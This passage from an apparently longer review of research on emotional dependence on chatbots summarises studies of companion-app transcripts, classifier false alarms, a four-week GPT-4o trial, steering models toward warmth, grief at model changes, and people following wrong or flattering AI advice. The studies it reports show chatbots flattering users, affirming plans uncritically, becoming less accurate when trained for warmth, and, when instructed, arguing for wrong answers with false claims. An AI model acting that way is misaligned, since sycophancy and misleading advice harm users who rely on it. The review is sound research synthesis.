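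People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. Moderate and severe cases became more common in this sample over the year, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more open, or different people were leaving ratings.

Conversations with more severe attachment or reliance also had higher rates of disempowerment potential. This resembles the overlap between emotional and decision dependence in the LLM-D12 surveys, and it has a similar weakness. The same model rated everything from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could get higher ratings on every measure.

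### Signs of overreliance in companion chats

Emotional reliance is much easier to find on services designed for companionship. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were only role-play. Human coders marked 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm connected to the relationship with the chatbot.

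At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of transcripts but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five transcripts accounted for 61% of the messages with such a behaviour. The coders found harm in 12 transcripts, or 10.5%.

The 63.2% figure is high mainly because it includes some very ordinary behaviours. The most widespread was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which included asking it for a story about its "life as a spy". The most frequent was sharing details of the user's private life. Both closely match items in the relationship half of the LLM-D12, and Nguyen and colleagues stress that neither is a problem by itself. The percentage also can't be compared with Anthropic's rates for single conversations, because a donated transcript may contain a person's whole history with a chatbot.

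Clearer signs of excess were much rarer. Five messages in the whole collection suggested that the chatbot had replaced the need to talk to others, and one showed someone compulsively returning to it. People may rarely do these things, or they may do them without telling the chatbot, since someone who stops calling her friends has no particular reason to mention it. The transcripts also gave little chance to see a habit form, because half of the 63 people whose files had usable dates had histories of about two and a half hours or less.

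Comfort and decisions often appeared together in these chats. In 13 transcripts, users let the chatbot settle emotionally important questions, such as whether they were overthinking a relationship problem. One user asked for advice about her boyfriend, then told the chatbot she would hold it responsible if they broke up and things went badly.

The study can't establish that overreliance led to harm. It counted emotional dependence as an overreliance behaviour and dependency as a type of harm, the second most frequent, so some of the overlap between overreliance and harm comes from counting much the same thing twice. Several users were also upset about infidelity, debt or family conflict. The coders tried to exclude distress unrelated to the chatbot, but that is hard to judge from a transcript.

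### Why most flags can be wrong

Classifiers have the same problem with false alarms as questionnaire cut-offs, and it gets worse as the behaviour gets rarer. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,200 shows severe attachment, and a classifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 1.2 million conversations, 1,000 are real cases, and the classifier flags 900 of them. It also flags 11,990 of the other 1,199,000, so only about 7% of its 12,890 flags are right. A company that counted every flag as a real case would report a rate of 1 in 93 instead of 1 in 1,200.

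Anthropic's classifier can't have made errors that often, because it rated only 1 conversation in 1,200 as severe attachment in total. Its false alarm rate can therefore be no higher than about 0.083%. But much smaller error rates still matter, as this relationship shows:

flagged rate = share of real cases caught × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The table assumes that a classifier flags 1 conversation in 1,200 and catches 90% of real cases. The false alarm rates are hypothetical.

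| False alarm rate | Share of flags that are right | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 in 1,080 |
| 0.02% | 76% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 0.04% | 52% | 1 in 2,100 |
| 0.08% | 4% | 1 in 27,000 |

To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate was below 0.04%, researchers would need about 7,500 hand-labelled ordinary conversations with no false alarms. Filtering out technical conversations first helps, because they then can't cause false alarms in the main classifier.

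OpenAI acknowledges the same problem with its own rates. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. If the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, 400,000 of those people would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues reasonably regard their estimates of actual harm as probably too low, since many people never tell a chatbot about their regrets, but false alarms would raise those estimates. A false alarm in one of every 10,000 conversations would account for more than half of the cases in which users seemed to act against their values.

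A classifier can score well despite this problem if researchers test it on a sample with many real cases. Nguyen and colleagues found that language models could satisfactorily detect 12 of their 14 behaviours, using samples with one real case for every four other messages. The best detector for deferring to the chatbot's emotional judgement scored 0.93 on a measure that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases caught. If both shares were 0.93, the detector would wrongly flag about 1.75% of other messages.

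This behaviour occurred in 87 of the 12,726 messages in the full collection. At the same error rates, the detector would catch 81 of them and wrongly flag about 220 others, so only 27% of its flags would be right. The real percentage may be higher, because half of the other messages in the test were deliberately difficult. Every detector missed all the messages about no longer needing other people and the one message about compulsive return.

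As with questionnaire scores, such errors matter less for comparisons than for judging individuals. If the error rate stays the same, a large rise in flags from one month to the next probably reflects a real change. But a chatbot that responded to each flag by urging the user to see a therapist would often interrupt someone who was joking, writing fiction or having one bad evening.

### What happens outside the conversation

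When a woman asks a chatbot "should I take the job?", the record usually ends with the chatbot's answer and doesn't show what she decided. Even if she replies "thanks, I'll do that," she has only stated an intention. Experiments on advice rely on a person's answers before and after receiving it, and a chat log often contains neither.

The log also doesn't show who else she talks to. Sharma and colleagues tried to infer this from what users said, and judged that about a quarter of those with moderate or severe reliance had no working support from other people. But a user may call her friends useless after a quarrel and have dinner with them the next day, and another may never mention that she talks only to the chatbot. So researchers can't tell from the log alone whether the chatbot has replaced support from other people or provided support the user didn't have.

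Conversation records show her regret only if she expresses it to the chatbot, and Sharma and colleagues would count it only if she did so in the same conversation. If she said in a new chat a month later that the job had been a mistake, they would count the original conversation as one without regret. A follow-up survey could catch regrets like hers.

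## How does emotional dependence change over weeks of use?

In one large trial, average emotional dependence on ChatGPT barely changed over four weeks. In another, people grew sadder about parting from a chatbot even as they found it somewhat less appealing. These results are compatible because the first trial measured severe dependence and the second measured a much milder attachment. Most participants in both trials chatted for only five to ten minutes a day, so neither trial shows what happens to someone who talks to a companion chatbot for hours every night.

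### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the first trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed it. Participants used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot and one of three kinds of conversation, making nine groups.

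The versions were text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice. The researchers instructed the neutral voice to be formal and efficient, and the engaging voice to express feelings and reflect the user's emotions. People assigned to personal conversations got a daily prompt about their own lives, such as what they were most grateful for. Non-personal prompts covered subjects such as budgeting and the history of technology. People assigned to open-ended conversations talked about whatever they liked.

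Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence with five items from a questionnaire about human relationships, reworded to refer to a chatbot. The items are strongly worded; one reads, "When the chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness". Another 11 items, from the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, measured problematic use. Participants first answered both sets at the end of week one, so the trial didn't measure any change during the first week. Their average scores were then 1.45 out of 5 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, where 1 is the lowest possible score.

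Fang and colleagues first analysed everyone's scores week by week. Dependence changed by −0.01 points a week, too little to distinguish from zero, and problematic use did not change. Neither the chatbot version nor the topic had a clear effect on either measure. When the researchers instead compared scores at the end of week four, adjusting for each person's earlier score, age, gender and time spent chatting, they did find differences between groups.

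| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Difference in dependence (points) | Significant with one row per person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | Yes | −0.07 | No (p about 0.10) |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | Yes | −0.11 | Yes (p about 0.01) |
| Personal topics, compared with open-ended | Yes | −0.06 | No (p about 0.19) |
| Non-personal topics, compared with open-ended | Yes | +0.02 | No (p about 0.7) |
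| Each standard deviation of extra daily time | No | +0.11 | Yes (p below 0.001) |
| Additional rise per standard deviation of time with non-personal topics | Topic only | +0.05 | No (p about 0.22) |

The last column is needed because the standard errors in the second analysis, which measure the uncertainty around its estimates, are probably too small. The published statistics imply 4,905 rows of data from 981 people, or five each, although each person had only one final score. Counting each score five times shrinks the standard errors by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The p-values in the table (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect) are approximately corrected for this. Another analysis in the paper's appendix has standard errors of about the corrected size, and there too the engaging voice has a clear effect on dependence while personal topics do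 not.

Differences in problematic use followed the same pattern but were even smaller, at 0.04 points or less. These results don't support the fear that a warmer voice makes people more dependent, but they don't show that voice protects people either. Participants with the engaging voice chose to chat for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. The analysis adjusts for time spent chatting, so it leaves out any dependence that a voice creates by keeping people talking longer.

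### Time spent with the chatbot

People who chatted for longer were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, lonelier and less sociable at the end of the trial, and showed more problematic use. These are only correlations, because participants were randomly assigned a chatbot but chose how long to use it. Adjusting for people's earlier scores rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that heavy users were already worse off. But events during the month could still explain the correlations. For example, someone whose partner leaves in week two may chat more and also become lonelier.

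The links are also modest. Phang and colleagues, reporting on the same trial, found a correlation of −0.22 between time spent using the chatbot and change in socialising, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. People who socialised less at the start later used the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). To measure the effect of time itself, researchers would have to assign some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for an hour.

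On average, participants became less lonely over the four weeks, but they also socialised less. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so either change might be due to the season or the holidays.

### Why might practical conversation go with emotional dependence?

Among heavy users, dependence was higher in the group with non-personal topics than in the group with open-ended topics. This gap grew by 0.05 points on a five-point scale with each standard deviation of extra daily time, so it was 0.1 points larger for someone two standard deviations above the average than for an average user. The difference is small, but it goes against the natural assumption that people become emotionally dependent by talking about their feelings.

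In several non-personal prompts, participants asked for practical advice, such as whether to confront a noisy neighbour, how to decline an invitation or how to handle a colleague who missed deadlines. Fang and colleagues suggest that heavy users may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and lose confidence in their own. Such a person could agree with "I always need the chatbot to be available" without wanting comfort from it. The questionnaire would then measure something close to the instrumental dependency of the LLM-D12.

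The researchers randomly assigned conversation topics, but not how long people chatted. People with non-personal topics chatted less on average than people with open-ended ones (4.9 minutes a day compared with 6.0), so those who became heavy users anyway may have been unusually keen on chatbots to begin with. Participants could also use their accounts freely outside the daily task, so someone whose prompt was to plan a dinner party may also have talked about her marriage.

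Fang and colleagues also note that chatbots gave more practical and less emotional replies in these conversations. A user who wants warmth and doesn't get it might keep coming back. The neutral voice was designed to be distant, so it provides a rough test of this idea. Dependence did not rise clearly faster over time with the neutral voice than with text, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

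The original p-value was 0.006, but it rises to about 0.22 when the analysis uses one row per person. If the topic had no effect, a difference at least this large would then appear by chance about one time in five.

There is stronger evidence that high problematic use after the first week was more likely to persist if people had non-personal topics. According to the published coefficients, someone who scored 2 after week one would finish about 0.23 points higher with non-personal topics than with open-ended ones, while an average participant would finish at almost the same level with either. This difference remains significant after the correction and doesn't depend on how long people chose to chat. But the same analysis found no such pattern for emotional dependence. Practical conversations may therefore sustain compulsive use in people already prone to it. The evidence that they create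 an emotional need is much weaker, but it is still a good reason to include people who use chatbots for tasks in studies of dependence.

### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Research on addiction distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a strong urge to play long after it stops being fun. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot that seeks a relationship can separate wanting from liking.

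Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta. Such a model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in these numbers, called a *steering vector*, that made the model more relationship-seeking, meaning more inclined to joke, talk about its own feelings and show interest in a bond with the user. They added or subtracted this vector in fixed amounts, like doses in a drug trial, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm).

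Written instructions to be warm are easier to use than steering, but users can talk a model out of them. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. However, stronger steering also made the model more sycophantic, so some of the effects may come from agreement rather than warmth.

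The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, and 91% of those who started the conversations finished. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned how strongly the chatbot sought or avoided a relationship (the dose), the subject (emotional matters or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares all relationship-seeking doses with all relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

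| Measure | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging (liking) | +7.4 | The advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2, not significant | No clear change in the difference |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over (wanting) | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, slightly faster with relationship-seeking AI |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, slightly faster with relationship-seeking AI |
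| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

Relationship-seeking AI therefore lost much of its extra appeal, while sadness at parting grew. Because the researchers assigned the doses at random, the average differences are good evidence of a causal effect. The growth in sadness is harder to interpret because it came mainly in the final week, when participants knew that the conversations were about to end for good. People may feel a little sad at the end of any month-long routine.

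The item is also mild: feeling "sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" is much less severe than feeling an unbearable emptiness. This probably explains much of the apparent disagreement with the GPT-4o trial, in which average dependence did not rise. People can easily become fonder of a chatbot without coming close to the need that the stronger items describe.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, counting any change, however small. They report that 23% showed signs of "dependency formation", meaning that wanting rose while liking fell. Wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%, so 28% would show this combination if the two changes were independent. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that liking and wanting mostly moved together.

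The comparison between groups is more informative than the 23% figure. Relationship-seeking AI produced about one more case for every 23 people than relationship-avoiding AI did. Relationship-seeking AI combined with emotional conversations produced about one more case for every 11 people than relationship-avoiding AI combined with political conversations.

The effects were strongest when the model was steered moderately toward warmth, at about +0.5, and very warm models put people off. The typical model released in 2025 behaved like the steered model at about +0.3, so ordinary chatbots were already close to the level that produced the most attachment.

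At the end of the study, participants could spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. They reported much more sadness at parting than those who didn't (66 compared with 36). But people with relationship-seeking AI were not clearly more likely to say goodbye than people with relationship-avoiding AI, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest version too.

Emotional conversations raised a combined measure of reliance by 8.6 points compared with political ones. The measure covered wanting to discuss problems or decisions with the AI and using its information or advice. This finding is compatible with the seemingly opposite GPT-4o result if practical reliance explains the latter, because the two trials used different comparison groups. Fang and colleagues' non-personal topics included help with everyday problems, whereas debating government policy gives a person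 few reasons to need a chatbot the next day.

### Do people feel better?

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt 2.5 points out of 100 better after talking to relationship-seeking AI than after talking to the colder versions, and this benefit shrank over the month. After four weeks, relationship-seeking AI had made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or to social health, which covered loneliness and social ties (0.04). The margins of error were narrow enough to rule out all but small effects on the average person.

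People who discussed emotional subjects finished with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed policy. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with a separate group who had used the chatbot only once, and found that the policy group had improved while the emotional group had not changed. This comparison is weaker evidence because the separate group was not randomly assigned, but it suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused harm.

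The evidence for benefit is stronger over short periods. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes research by De Freitas and colleagues in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, apparently because users felt heard. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites evidence that structured mental health programmes using AI reduced anxiety, especially among people who were lonelier or had less support. Unlike general chatbots, those programmes have a therapeutic purpose.

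Lasting benefits are harder to find. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a 21-day trial that assigned people to chat daily with a companion chatbot or to play word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Among those who replied four weeks later, 40 of 65 word-game players had continued after the trial, compared with 14 of 65 companion users. Three weeks with a companion doesn't seem particularly habit-forming for people who didn't seek one out.

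People who choose to use AI companions may respond differently. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* also describes research in which lonely users turned to companions and then became more isolated from other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use of companions predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. Neither finding comes from random assignment, so they don't show that the companions caused the isolation.

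These results can all be true, because a conversation may relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely a person usually is. In that case, a trial would find a benefit if it measured people right after they chatted, but not if it measured them a month later.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Companies sometimes change a chatbot's personality suddenly, which lets researchers observe how users react to losing the old one. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes how Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied two such changes. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, which many users found colder.

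De Freitas's team classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

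These are percentages of posts, not of users, and unhappy people have more reason to post after an unpopular update. De Freitas also points out that the words people use are not a clinical assessment.

An experiment in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) gives better evidence that the change itself causes grief. Some users of AI companions faced a companion that had become colder, with the option of restoring the original. They scored 39 for mourning, compared with 16 for users whose app stayed the same, a large difference (d = 0.92). The option to restore the original reduced but did not eliminate the sense that the companion had become someone else.

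Users reacted so strongly to GPT-5 that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) wrote, "I am in full grief mode today." Yet GPT-4o produced no average rise in dependence in Fang and colleagues' trial. These findings can both be true because, if one user in 1,000 became intensely attached, a trial with 981 people would include about one of them, but a service with hundreds of millions of users would have hundreds of thousands.

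### Taking AI away from ordinary users

Most people who lose access to a chatbot may cope quite well. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services. The study was not restricted to one ChatGPT model.

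People who went without AI for two weeks showed no significant change in emotional state compared with those who went without it for one day, but their loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more, and they saw more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so a chatbot may displace human contact even when people don't use it for company.

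The effects are small, and several features of the experiment could have influenced them. People in the two-week group earned an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group, and everyone knew which group they were in. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The researchers also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who couldn't bear being without an AI companion would probably have refused, so the experiment shows little about the people most likely to be dependent.

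### Is grief a sign of dependence?

Some of the Reddit users were clearly distressed, but people are also distressed when they lose friends. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can give people a sense of security. He thinks the danger is that a company's decisions can then hurt them.

Grief is therefore good evidence of attachment but weak evidence of dependence. How a person lived before the loss is a better indication of dependence. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who found it painful to quit Character.AI or to lose favourite characters. One had been skipping meals to stay in bed with the app, and another had stopped answering the friend who introduced them to it. The chatbot was displacing food and friendship while it was still available. Someone who mourns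 GPT-4o for a fortnight but has kept up with her friends and work may have been attached to it without depending on it.

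## How far do people follow AI advice that is wrong or does not help them?

People who consult a chatbot about a reasoning puzzle usually adopt its answer, even when it is wrong. In a large trial of advice on personal problems, three-quarters of participants said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but they ended up no happier than people who had chatted about hobbies. Trusting an adviser more doesn't always change what people do, however. In an experiment on charitable giving, participants trusted AI advisers far more than human ones but gave similar amounts whichever kind advised them.

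### Wrong answers to reasoning puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10.

In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone, and 238 could consult GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. It briefly explained each answer and sounded confident when it was wrong.

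Participants opened the chatbot for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out their own.

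The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because the researchers didn't record a first answer and many people would have made the tempting mistake anyway. Comparing the groups gives a better estimate. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, although people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If it made no difference when nobody opened it, the loss per consultation was:

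14.3 / 52.8 = 0.27

In about 27 of every 100 consultations, the chatbot led people to give a wrong answer instead of a right one. In most of the other cases where people adopted its wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong without it. The effect is still large, given that people were free to ignore the chatbot.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get wrong answers from it more often were not clearly less confident.

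In this experiment, people who trusted AI more opened the chatbot more often, and their odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave then tested whether money and feedback would make people more careful. In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they were right. This group still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but rejected them 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants without money or feedback. Because the same people got both, the experiment can't show which made them more careful.

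### Do people learn to ignore a chatbot that keeps getting things wrong?

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that feedback makes a big difference even without money. They had students answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot and answered them again. The researchers told the model, GPT-4.5 in the first experiment, which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims.

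The third experiment had 420 students. In the first four rounds, some students had a chatbot that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth round, the chatbot always argued for a wrong answer to a question that the student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Some students saw the correct answer after every round, and some got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer in the fifth round.

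| Form of advice | Saw correct answers? | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Students who never saw the correct answers were about as likely to give in to a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row as to one that had always been right. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, since each figure comes from only 39 to 61 students. Students who saw the correct answers learned to discount the inaccurate chatbot, though about a fifth still followed it.

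Feedback showing people that a chatbot has usually been reliable also makes them more vulnerable to its mistakes. After seeing it get four answers right, two-thirds of students gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of when the chatbot disagreed.

People were even easier to sway when they were unsure. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the fifth question was one the student had little confidence in answering, and about 90% switched to the chatbot's answer. The researchers estimated that roughly 40% would have switched by chance. Students followed the good and bad chatbots equally often, even though they rated the bad one as saying incorrect things more often (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

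A chatbot instructed to win an argument is more like a person deliberately misleading someone than like an ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake. The students also had little to lose by being wrong, although the instructions in the first two experiments warned them that the adviser might not always be correct. In both sets of experiments, the researchers decided how often the chatbot would be wrong, so the results show how people respond to wrong answers but not how often they would get them in ordinary use.

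The results without feedback are probably more relevant to personal decisions, because the outcomes of those decisions come late and depend on many things besides the advice. Jones and colleagues make the same point about financial, dietary and career advice.

### Advice on health, careers and relationships

The strongest evidence on personal advice comes from a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In July 2025, 2,302 UK adults chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about their situation. The researchers then randomly assigned most of them to discuss a problem of their own with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A control group talked to it about hobbies or interests.

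About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later, and the researchers asked whether they had followed the chatbot's advice. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had. In the control group, which had discussed hobbies and also received plenty of advice, 59.5% said they had.

Six in ten people in the control group said they followed suggestions about a hobby, so the question must be easy to say yes to, which makes the headline rate less impressive. The 16-point difference between the groups is more informative, because it shows that people were more likely to report following advice about a real problem.

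Luettgau and colleagues didn't check what participants had actually done, and they acknowledge that people may misremember or say what they think the researchers want to hear. The trial also didn't record what people were already planning to do, so a man who meant to see his doctor anyway would truthfully report following advice to go.

How often people in the trial reported following the chatbot's advice did not clearly depend on the stakes. A language model rated how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the main piece of advice in each conversation was. People reported following high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and 62% of those with the most severe problems said they had followed the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues explain in their work on overreliance that theories of reliance commonly assume people weigh what they stand to lose, but the trial found little sign of this.

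Luettgau and colleagues worry that people don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. They may be right, but the trial is weak evidence of this because the advice was mostly sound, and following sound advice on a serious problem isn't a mistake. A second model checked every reply and replaced any that it flagged as harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and judged only 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful. To test whether people become more careful as the stakes rise, researchers would have to give some of them bad advice on serious matters, which would be unethical.

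The rate of following the advice was 77.7% when the chatbot had access to participants' personal details and 73.6% when it did not. The researchers assigned access at random, so it probably caused this small increase. Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were also more likely to follow the advice, but the trial can't show why.

People may be less likely to follow AI advice when the reasoning behind it is poor. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the badly justified advice.

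Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety and other aspects of health into one wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored roughly 0.09 standard deviations lower than the control group, who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. The margin of error rules out an average benefit of more than about 0.04 over the control group.

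People who followed the advice felt better at the follow-up than people who didn't. This was also true in the control group, where the advice was about things like board games. The most plausible explanation is either that people who were ready to make changes were more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better, or that some people give favourable answers to every question.

Under the outcome standard that Ibrahim and colleagues propose, whether this is overreliance depends on what each person wanted. Someone who hoped to feel happier got no more from the advice than from a chat about gardening. But someone who wanted a better CV may have got one, and it might take months to affect her mood. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either conversation was better than nothing. It shows that people readily act on a chatbot's advice, or say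 they do, but it gives no sign that the advice improves their wellbeing.

### Trusting an adviser without changing course

Decisions about real money measure influence better than people's own reports do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Participants knew that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, some discussed the donation in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and some had no discussion. The final sample was 572 people, including the advisers.

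| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Trustworthiness, from 1 to 7 | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Conversations in which the adviser affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | – |
| Conversations in which the adviser suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |

People rated the AI adviser much more trustworthy (d = 0.92), more rational and more convincing than the human advisers, partly because the humans made little effort. They wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with 525 for the AI, and were less likely to give facts about the charity or reasons for their suggestions. Yet average donations did not differ significantly between any of the three groups.

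That result doesn't prove that AI advice had no effect. People with an AI adviser gave £4.60 less on average than people with no adviser, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about £10.30 less to £1.10 more. The experiment therefore can't rule out that AI advice cut donations by a third. The evidence that AI and human advisers had similar effects is somewhat stronger.

The advice itself may explain why greater trust did not lead to different donations. Human and AI advisers suggested almost the same amounts, and the AI usually affirmed what the person already planned to do, so someone could trust it completely and still donate the amount they first had in mind. The AI never challenged a plan outright, and human advisers did so in only 3% of conversations.

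The chatbot's suggestions also depended heavily on the conversation. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversations with participants it suggested giving £36.70 on average. Maier and colleagues conclude that tests of a model on its own may not show what advice it will give to people.

An adviser's influence is easier to see when the adviser takes a side. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, AI and human advisers argued for particular answers to factual questions, and students followed the AI advisers 83% of the time and the human advisers 65% of the time. Students had reason to think that an adviser might know better because the questions had right answers, but people may see no need to defer to anyone when deciding how much of their own prize to give away.

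The donation experiment is also a reason for caution about self-reports like those in the personal advice trial. People with an AI adviser reported changing their minds slightly more in response to the advice than people with a human adviser (2.9 compared with 2.4), but the two groups' donations showed no such difference.

### Compliments, agreement and trust

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) tested how compliments and agreement from a chatbot affected the trust of 224 people. The chatbot either complimented the user or kept a neutral tone, and it either shifted its position towards the user's or kept its own. People found the neutral chatbot more authentic and trusted it more when it shifted towards their view, but they found the complimentary chatbot less authentic and trusted it less when it did so.

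The natural explanation is that praise makes agreement look insincere. If a chatbot first disagrees with a woman about her sister, then calls her very perceptive and agrees with her, she may suspect that it would agree with anyone. Without the praise, the switch seems to be a response to her argument. The chatbot that doesn't praise her poses the greater risk of overtrust, because its agreement is weak evidence that she is right and nothing in its tone makes her suspect this.

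The donation experiment fits this pattern. People who felt their adviser had agreed with them and reassured them were less likely to think it had tried to manipulate them (a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisers). They also trusted it somewhat more.

People may still be more likely to follow a chatbot that flatters them. Of the strategies that Jones and colleagues examined, flattering the student had the strongest association with winning the argument. In the personal advice trial, people were more likely to report following the advice if the chatbot had flattered them more, although its overall sycophancy score made no clear difference. Neither study varied flattery at random, so the chatbot may simply have paid more compliments to people who were already starting to agree with it. But flattery may make people trust a chatbot less and follow it more, which researchers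 would miss if they only surveyed trust.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

Making chatbots more comforting can also make their advice worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer, with more empathy and validation, while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two versions of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

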